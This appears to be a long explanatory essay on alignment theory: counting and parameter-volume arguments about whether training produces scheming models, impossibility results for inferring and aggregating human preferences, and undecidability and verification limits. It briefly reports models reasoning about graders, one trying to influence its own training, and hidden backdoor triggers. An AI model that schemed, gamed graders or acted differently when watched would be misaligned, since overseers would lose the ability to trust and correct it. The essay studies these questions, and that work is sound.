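The network was trained on 992 addition problems. About 10^(430,096,561) functions get all of these right, and of those, fewer than one in 10^(184,000,000) get even half of the remaining problems right. If training were equally likely to pick any function that fits, a network would in practice never learn addition from 992 examples, but networks do generalise from them. Wider networks also usually generalise better than narrow ones, although they can represent more functions that generalise badly.

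Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on held-back data. They found many "poisoned" networks with near-perfect training accuracy and less than 53% accuracy on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Some were close in parameter space to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

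Belrose and Pope blame the failure of counting arguments on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we treat every angle at which a falling die could come to rest as equally likely, we miss the fact that it almost never stays balanced on a corner. If the only two possibilities are that something happens or doesn't, everything has a probability of one half. Thorstad's Dreamland raises the same problem for counts of reward functions.

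### Functions and parameter settings

Alex Turner, who had commented on a draft of the essay, thought the main mistake was to count functions at all. Gradient descent moves through parameter settings, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but replied that the arguments he found convincing had always been about parameter settings. In his example, a learner sees some points on a straight line. Many programs draw that line, since one can take the shortest and add any amount of junk that changes nothing. It is therefore a mistake to count only one way to draw the line and conclude that memorising should win because there are many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

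Suppose every program is 100 bits long, encoding the line takes 20 bits, and memorising the points takes 70. A program for the line has 80 bits left over, so there are 2⁸⁰ versions of it. A memorising program has 30 bits left for junk and for arbitrary values away from those points, so there are at most 2³⁰ of them. Programs for the line therefore outnumber memorising programs by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Counting implementations gives the right answer instead of the absurd one that comes from counting functions, and it agrees with what Mingard and colleagues found in real networks.

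This rescues the form of the argument but not its conclusion. Suppose that each extra bit halves a model's probability. Suppose also that there is one non-scheming goal and 1,000 scheming goals, all equally complex, and that scheming takes m further bits for reasoning about training and hiding one's aims. The odds in favour of scheming are then

1,000 / 2^m

The odds are about 31 to 1 in favour of scheming if m is 5, and about 33 to 1 against if m is 15. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Turner made this objection to Hubinger, who had acknowledged that researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to do the count. Hubinger said he usually reasons with simpler stand-ins, such as a preference for small circuits or fast programs. Those can suggest hypotheses, but applying them to a large network requires another bridge assumption, that they match gradient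 descent well enough.

### What measuring volume could show

Researchers can try to measure volumes in parameter space directly. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because good solutions take up much more of parameter space than bad ones, and gradient descent mostly ends up in the regions with the largest volume. If this were true of large models, researchers could in principle compare the volumes of scheming and non-scheming solutions to estimate the odds that training produces a scheming one.

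Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on small image networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. A sampling method from physics let them estimate how many of the settings that fit the training images perfectly reach each level of accuracy on new ones. They compared the most common level with the result of gradient descent. These are the figures for their basic network and a set of handwritten digits, where guessing would give 10%:

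| Training images | Typical network that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Randomly chosen networks that fit 30 images did much better than guessing, so the architecture supplies some useful bias without gradient descent. Networks trained by gradient descent did better still, and with little data they were about twice as accurate. The gap generally shrank as data grew, though not in every network. A count over parameter settings is therefore a much better guide than a count over functions, but at these scales it still leaves out something important about training. Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks differ from typical ones and that they weren't trying to model large-scale training.

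For larger networks, researchers can only estimate the volume around a particular solution. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured how far they could move the parameters in various directions before the network's behaviour changed noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, they estimated that random parameters would land in this region about once in 10^(360,000,000) tries. They also found that a poisoned image network had a smaller volume than a normal one, and they could detect this from training images on which the two behaved alike.

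That last result is the most relevant to scheming, because a schemer would also behave like an aligned model in training. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help to detect scheming, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. A follow-up, EleutherAI's *inductive bias*, found that volume did not predict how well small networks learned a kind of arithmetic. Networks with two different activation functions had similar volumes, but one type learned to generalise more often. Researchers would also need schemers to measure, and a model deliberately trained to scheme may differ in volume from one that came to scheme by itself.

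### What refuting the count leaves open

Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody doesn't support a number that low. It shows that one argument for scheming is unreliable, which is a reason to ignore that argument and look at the remaining evidence.

Carlsmith replied with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it is reasonable to give a high probability to Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrong about his leisure, but this is hardly a reason to be confident that he avoided Chinese food. For that, we would need to know what Bob likes. Similarly, someone who argues from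 the absence of overfitting has to say what kind of model training favours and show that schemers are not of that kind.

This is a strong reply, because a schemer does well on new examples of the training tasks as part of its plan, and so doesn't overfit in the ordinary sense. Carlsmith adds that a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so even a bias towards behaving consistently might not rule out scheming. We can therefore learn almost nothing about whether networks scheme from the fact that they generalise well to held-back data.

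Belrose and Pope offer some positive evidence against scheming. They argue that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that nobody is watching. They also think scheming requires chains of reasoning that would be hard to fit into a network that works like a collection of shallow ones. Carlsmith found these arguments more interesting than the philosophy of indifference, and said that good evidence about training's biases could quickly outweigh any counting argument. But both points are weaker for current models, which can write out long chains of reasoning and sometimes remark that they may be in a test.

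Other arguments for scheming don't rely mainly on counting. In one, a model first acquires a goal that happens to correlate with high reward, as the CoinRun agent did. Later it learns enough about its training to realise that performing well in training would protect this goal. Whether that happens depends on the order in which the model learns things, which neither counting functions nor measuring volume takes into account.

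Turner's conclusion was narrower than the essay's. It covered models that developers pretrain and then lightly fine-tune on human feedback, and excluded those they deliberately train to be autonomous agents. One commenter accepted the main point for the first group but still put the probability of scheming at about 5%. The commenter also described training a model for a very long time on the outcomes of varied tasks, until it learns to pursue goals in general. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, but not that it would lead to disaster by default. Developers now do much more training on outcomes than they did in 2024, and researchers can examine the results directly. OpenAI found reasoning about graders in its models, and GLM-5.3 occasionally tried to influence its own training. This evidence is limited, but it bears on scheming more directly than a count of possible goals does.

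## Impossibility results about inferring and combining human preferences

Even if training reliably gave a network the goal that developers reward, developers would still have to find out what people want. Chatbot developers mostly do this by asking raters to pick the better of two answers and training a second network, called the reward model, to predict the raters' picks. This requires inferring preferences from behaviour and then combining the preferences of people who disagree. Theorists have proved impossibility results about both steps.

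### Three explanations of the same choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person's behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function R and a hidden planner p. R represents what the person wants. The planner turns R into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer p and R from it. To make this as easy as possible, the paper assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

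Suppose an office worker takes the lift when it is empty and the stairs when it is crowded. At least three pairs produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for the worker's actual choices, 0 for the alternatives |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for the worker's actual choices, 0 for the alternatives |
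| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

An assistant acting on the first pair would hold an empty lift for the worker. One acting on the second would send the worker up the stairs, and one acting on the third would have no reason to do either. Watching the worker for longer can't show which pair is right, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation.

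Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy. The assistant can't avoid this problem by hedging, because whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest loss possible for any policy.

### Why simplicity does not help

The original no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies once simple functions get more weight than complex ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that weighting by simplicity doesn't solve the problem for preferences. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pairs in the table come close to this limit. For instance, the first reward function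 works like the utility function Shah built for an arbitrary policy, and needs only the policy and one short instruction.

A reasonable pair also has to specify where the person goes wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A description of what these people wanted has to separate the effect of the number from their liking for chocolate, and the policy doesn't separate the two. Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, a pair from the table takes 100 bits more than the policy, and a reasonable pair takes 1,000 bits more than the policy. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, the pair from the table is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the reasonable pair.

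These numbers are invented, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable pairs are more complex but don't prove it. They argue this partly because people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years and not found one. But they did prove that reversing both parts of a reasonable pair adds almost nothing to its length in any sensible programming language. In the reversed pair, the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

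### Ambiguity that remains with a known planner

Economists and reinforcement learning researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming a planner, such as one that picks better options more often according to a fixed formula. Some ambiguity remains even then. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that holds however much data one has. For any function Φ of the state, the reward function

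r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r.

Suppose that under r a commuter gets 0 for travelling to the office and 10 for working there, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at the office and 0 elsewhere. Under r′, travelling is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and working is worth 10 − 10 = 0. For a commuter at home, going to work is worth 9 under both reward functions, so they predict the same choice. But the commuter likes the work under r and the journey under r′, so if the office closed, a commuter with r would stay at home and one with r′ would still travel.

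Seeing what the commuter does after the closure would therefore help. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, but not the kind that comes from an unknown planner. With real data, the observer also has to guess what people believe and how patient they are, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone does not determine these either. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, gives the example of people who seem to prefer staying at home but may have children to look after or no usable transport. Researchers can always add a condition that leaves only one reward function, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does, but they are assuming that the condition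 holds for the person.

Comparisons between chatbot answers similarly leave raters' preferences ambiguous. Suppose raters prefer one answer to another 73% of the time. They may have weighed a moderate difference carefully, barely noticed a large one, or seen no difference and tended to pick whichever answer came first. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate these explanations, and that a larger reward model or more data of the same kind would not help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer's reward as an average with some spread. Comparisons can't determine the scale of these values, because doubling every average and every spread changes no comparison. Adding two judgements about each answer on its own can determine it.

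### What human language adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to a real system only if the system infers wants from behaviour alone, with no prior assumptions about how the two are related. People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they clearly don't meet these conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

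Language models are trained on a lot of text in which people explain themselves, regret their choices and accuse each other of self-deception. Such statements are behaviour too, and an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward function would also produce the sentence "I wish I could stop smoking". But the text contains many examples of people describing what someone did, then judging what that person wanted and where they went wrong. A network can learn to imitate these judgements from examples, even though they can't be derived from behaviour. If developers accept human judgement as the standard, and it is hard to see what else they could use, the theorem doesn't stop a model from meeting that standard in ordinary cases.

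Human judgement leaves many questions unsettled, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects what people report about their own values. A model trained on this text has learned many standards, and its developers have to decide which to use. The text is also a poor guide to situations that nobody has faced. A model that can predict what people would judge best will not necessarily act on that prediction.

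Besides studying behaviour, an observer can look inside the decision-maker for evidence of what it wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and think that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think that he has the better hand. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites. If her decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she will probably win, she wants the money. If it assesses Bob's confidence and calls when she will probably lose, she wants to flatter him. But the observer can only tell these procedures apart by already knowing what their parts represent, which is hard to work out for a brain.

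### Arrow's theorem and three raters

Suppose someone solved the inference problem and knew exactly how every rater ranks every answer. The rankings would still conflict. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked for a rule that turns any collection of individual rankings into one group ranking and meets these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- Whether the group ranks X above Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
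- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of them when there are three or more options. A small example suggests why:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Cem | Z | X | Y |

Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as on the company board with cyclic votes, so no ranking can follow all of them. If the rule ranks Y above X, siding with Ben against the other two, then independence requires it to side with Ben whenever the three split this way over X and Y, whatever anyone thinks of Z. Arrow's proof shows that this sort of power over one pair of options extends to other pairs until one person decides the whole ranking.

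*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem directly to training on human feedback. Later work is more careful. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such impossibilities suggestive but not decisive for reward models, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) accepts that Arrow's formal conditions don't transfer directly. The theorem is about rules that take complete rankings of a fixed list, whereas a reward model is fitted to scattered comparisons and has to score answers that nobody has rated. Studying what reward-model training does when raters disagree, and which of Arrow's conditions it violates, is more useful than applying the theorem directly.

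### One score for everybody

The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and predicts that raters will prefer a to b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Training picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) apply this to a cycle in which every majority is two thirds, as it is for Ana, Ben and Cem. To predict these majorities, X has to score ln 2, or about 0.69, more than Y, Y has to score 0.69 more than Z, and Z has to score 0.69 more than X. No scores can satisfy all three conditions, because X would have to score about 2.08 more than itself. The best fit gives all three the same score, so the reward model treats them as a tie.

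Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, an answer's average win rate against the others, if data are unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often and each answer can have any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual average win rate, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so answers that win more often have higher scores.

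*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three people rank three colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue.

| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins the Borda count, although a majority puts blue first. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. Without green, blue would have won by three votes to two.

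Reward-model training thus gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is reasonable. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe weakening this condition as the general lesson of Arrow's theorem. But without the condition, the result depends on which answers developers choose to compare. Those answers usually come from a language model, which may produce one idea in twenty wordings and another in one. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores of unrelated answers. Weighting each answer by how unusual it is fixes this, but requires choosing a way to measure similarity.

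Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. If the three people who like blue best pretended to like red least, blue would win with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red.

### Outvoted minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to minorities with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose these well-off students make up 80% of users and each loses 1 unit of utility from the information, while each of the others gains 10. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor responses without the information, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The comparisons would be the same if the poorer students gained only 0.1 each, and then leaving it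 out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from such data.

This limit comes from what comparisons contain, so a different voting rule would not remove it. The Borda count is also not always bad for minorities. In the colour example, it picked the compromise that nobody ranked last over a colour that two of the five people liked least. Maximising average utility is risky too, because it gives the most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

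### When every rater agrees

With a separate score for each answer, a reward model at least respects unanimous preferences. Real reward models compute the score from features of the answer, so changing one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can then rank two answers against the wishes of every rater. Here is a small case based on their proof:

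| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to two thirds of raters (detail + 4 × warmth) | Value to the rest (−detail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks C slightly higher. It gives detail a weight of about 0.34 and warmth about 0.19, so C scores 0 and D scores about −0.002. C and D are so alike that comparing them hardly affects the fit, so the comparisons with A and B determine the weights. The fit therefore also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking (A, B, D, C), although different weights would.

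Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that respects both unanimous preferences and a consistent majority ranking, provided that each rater's own ranking fits some set of weights. They stress that their results are theoretical. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. They also found that a linear reward model respects unanimity under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the differences are all the same size, though it may still go against a majority.

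### Tests on real preference data

These proofs show that failures can happen, but not how often they do. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) looked for such failures in a dataset where groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under discussion. They fitted linear reward models to 500 randomly chosen questions at a time, using features from an existing language model. The standard method reversed 22.7% of majority preferences and 2.2% of unanimous ones. Their own method, which counts violations more directly, reversed 1.7% and 0.4%. The features could therefore express most of the preferences, but training with the standard loss didn't find the right weights. However, they appear to have counted reversals among the same preferences they fitted, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better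 on new statements. Companies also usually train the features, which may reduce reversals.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's public preference data. Raters had judged half of the response pairs by each criterion, but the reward model's training data did not show which one they had used. The researchers then tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

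| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the model predicted a range of scores for each answer, and the researchers used the low end. This penalizes answers that are helpful but harmful, because their ranges are wide. The model did not need labels identifying which aim a rater had in mind. The range preserves some of the disagreement that a single score would lose.

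Disagreement between people is harder to remove. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on the pooled choices of people from 75 countries correctly predicted 64% of the choices of people it had not seen. Guessing would give 50%, though some of the errors must come from careless or arbitrary choices rather than disagreement. Dong and colleagues also found, in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, that more detailed features can increase the total error. More detail lets the reward model distinguish more answers, but it also exposes more preference cycles that no score can fit. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

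It is less clear how much cycles matter in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if preferences are random, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three raters who rank at random, any three answers form a cycle one time in 18, so the probability of at least one cycle among 300 answers is at least 99.7%. But real raters don't rank at random, since they mostly agree that a correct answer is better than nonsense. A cycle among bad answers also does no harm if everyone prefers some other answer to all of them.

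### Choices the theorems leave to developers

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that we can't infer people's preferences from their behaviour without assumptions about how they plan. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all his conditions for every possible set of preferences. Both mean that developers have to make choices that the data can't determine, though neither rules out a chatbot that most people find acceptable.

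The choice of voting rule can matter a great deal. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in a cycle, puts B first. Developers may pick a rule without noticing. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the colour example, blue would then win. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training losses that imitate several voting rules,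 so that developers can choose one deliberately.

Developers can also give up the single score and use Nash learning from human feedback to look for a policy whose answers no other policy's answers would beat on average. If Ana, Ben and Cem were the only raters, that policy would give X, Y and Z a third of the time each. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare when only comparisons are available, and that standard training has a worse one.

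Collecting more comparisons from each rater would address the Pell Grant problem more directly. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater instead of one can be used to identify the mix of preferences in a population. Developers could then decide how much weight to give a small group with a lot at stake.

Personalised models avoid some of these conflicts, because a chatbot can give Ana short answers and Ben long ones. This works when the answer affects only the user, but not when people disagree about whether the chatbot should assist with something that could hurt others, because that rule has to be the same for everyone.

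## Proofs that alignment is undecidable or that errors are unavoidable

Developers need to check that a model behaves as they intended. Some writers argue that this is mathematically impossible, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it behaves well. Others cite proofs that any language model will sometimes state falsehoods. Both arguments rely on the assumption that the worst case over all programs or all inputs is representative of ordinary use.

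### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone had such an algorithm, they could write a new program that reads the code of any program, uses the algorithm to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code, and then does the opposite. When the new program receives its own code, it runs forever if the algorithm predicts that it will stop, and stops if the algorithm predicts that it will run forever. So the algorithm is wrong about at least one program.

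Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as "never produces a forbidden output". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as "has fewer than 100 lines of code".

The proof for forbidden outputs builds a wrapper around an arbitrary program and an input to it. The wrapper ignores whatever the user types, runs the program on that input without showing the results, and then prints the forbidden text. It therefore prints the text if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program ever prints the text would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

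Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, applied the theorem to AI. They define alignment by a judge, a program that reads an input and the AI's output and accepts or rejects the output. Their result requires that the judge accept at least one output for every input, that it reject some output, and that the AI can be any program. As an illustration, they describe an AI that contains a copy of its own verifier, runs it on its own code, and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

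### One procedure for all programs

The theorem shows that no single procedure can judge every program correctly. But a developer has only one network to check, and many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. Melo and colleagues accept this and call "arbitrary" the key word in their result.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system "will display undecidable and irreducible behavior". But a system that can run any program may still have predictable limits. For example, a computer whose printer has no letter X will never print an X, whatever it computes.

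For a language model with a bounded context, the question is decidable in principle because the number of possible inputs is finite (10⁵⁰⁰⁰ in the earlier example of 1,000-token texts). If the model always picks its most probable token and its answers have a maximum length, a computer could run the model on every input and check for the forbidden output. Agarwal grants in *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) that Rice's theorem does not cover deployed models with fixed contexts and finite numerical precision, and limits the undecidability claim to architectures that can simulate any computer.

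This exhaustive check is infeasible in practice. A computer that had tested a billion billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ of them. The developer therefore needs a shortcut, and a different group of theorems concerns whether one exists.

### When a finite check takes too long

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) relies mainly on complexity theory, which studies how long computations take. It assumes that advanced systems can represent very complicated functions, that a system counts as safe only if no input leads to catastrophe, that a higher error rate never means a lower risk, and that society's tolerance for catastrophic errors shrinks towards zero as systems become more capable.

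The central proof turns a logical formula with m true-or-false variables into a policy. The policy reads the variables' values and behaves safely if they make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false. For example, "a or b" is false only when a and b are both false, so its policy is unsafe on one input in four. A policy is perfectly safe only if its formula is true in all 2ᵐ cases. A failure is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can determine whether every such formula is always true in time polynomial in its length. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no such method exists. Agarwal cites a similar 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues for a common type of neural network.

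These results show that no method can be fast on every network, not just that brute force is slow. Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a capable misaligned system would search for edge cases, that it might behave well only during tests, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. Those are good reasons to care about every input to a given network. But the hardness proof depends on the hardest networks that anyone could construct, and a trained network may not be one of them.

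Yao describes a policy that a saboteur could build, whose catastrophic behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key. Finding the trigger is as hard as breaking the cryptography. This is a strong reason not to trust a model from an unreliable supplier just because it passed an inspection, but it is weaker evidence about a network trained by gradient descent without a saboteur.

Yao also claims that the barrier remains when society tolerates a small error rate, such as one in a billion. The proof does not support this, because it only covers tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of variables. For a tolerance of one in a billion, m can be at most 29, and a computer can easily check all 2²⁹ cases, about 537 million. With more variables, the proof only covers smaller tolerances.

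Random testing can check whether an error rate is below a fixed tolerance, however many inputs are possible. If the error rate were one in a billion or more, the chance of 4.6 billion random inputs all passing would be at most about 1%. Yao points out that one in a billion may still be too high, since a system that made 1,000 decisions a second would then fail about every 11.6 days. Testing for a rate a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many inputs. The inputs also have to resemble those in real use, and the tester has to recognise failures. Random testing also doesn't protect against people who search for the rare inputs that cause failures. In 2023, Yotam Wolf and colleagues used a mathematical model of alignment to argue that people can still bring out bad behaviour if training has made it rarer without removing it.

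Two other arguments in *The Alignment Trap* are weaker. The first is that robustly safe networks have zero volume in parameter space, so training will almost never find them. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. But if so, whenever a network's margin exceeds the required level, all networks with close enough parameters exceed it too, and together they have positive volume. In Yao's simulation, which used a looser definition of safety, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the threshold, which would be almost impossible if such policies had zero volume. The second argument assumes that exactly one function is safe, so only 1 in 65,536 functions with four yes/no inputs would be safe. But most questions have many harmless answers, and, as with the counting arguments for scheming, the number of functions doesn't show which ones training is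 likely to produce.

### Testing a network and reading its weights

Agarwal organises these limits around three properties of a verifier. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system. A complete one certifies every aligned system. A tractable one has a running time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the network. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three properties under two assumptions. The first is that the systems are expressive enough. The second is that, for any finite set of test inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on those inputs although only one is aligned. The second assumption excludes definitions of alignment that concern only a fixed set of tests.

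In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between these values, so a verifier that never tests there cannot distinguish them. Any n tests leave an untested gap of at least 1/(n + 1), either between neighbouring test points or at one end of the range.

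A verifier that knows the requirement can tell the two systems in this example apart by testing the input 0.05, and one that can read the threshold doesn't need to test anything. In the proof, the verifier can learn only from the system's answers, although Agarwal's definition gives it the system itself. The result is therefore a limit on testing from outside. Developers can also read a model's weights, and although billions of weights are extremely hard to interpret, that difficulty doesn't come from the number of tests being finite.

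Some existing methods use the weights to certify infinitely many inputs in one calculation. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes with ranges, so if two inputs are each between 0.5 and 1, their sum must be between 1 and 2. But the ranges can become too wide. If a network subtracts one of these inputs from itself, the answer is always 0, but the method treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5.

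Agarwal tried this on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. Its output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified areas covering up to 49% of that region but failed at 64%, and for the whole region it guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002. The network was right on 95% of a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere, in which case it should not have been certified. The experiment shows how one method loses precision over larger regions, but it does not measure what every possible verifier would miss.

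Each pair of properties is achievable:

| Property given up | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers for bounded networks | Checking may take exponential time |
| Completeness | Interval bounds over a limited range of inputs | Some safe systems fail, and the certificate covers nothing outside the range |
| Soundness | Benchmarks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | A misaligned system may pass |

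Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which property they give up and which inputs the claim covers. That is good advice, and it doesn't depend on the impossibility proofs.

### Agents that keep notes or rewrite themselves

A language model that writes a single answer of limited length always stops. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly and feeds the results back to it. The published version of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a loop may never end, even if each call does. An agent can also save notes in files and read them later, so its behaviour may depend on far more text than fits in the model's context.

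For such agents, the wrapper from Rice's theorem is less artificial. Suppose a user asks an agent to run a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, and to send an email if the program finds one. If the agent follows these instructions and never runs out of time or memory, it will send the email if and only if the conjecture is false. A verifier would have to settle the conjecture to predict whether the agent will send the email.

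External memory only partly restores the problem, because real storage is finite. A megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so checking them all is possible in principle but not in practice. Strict undecidability requires storage and running time that can grow without limit.

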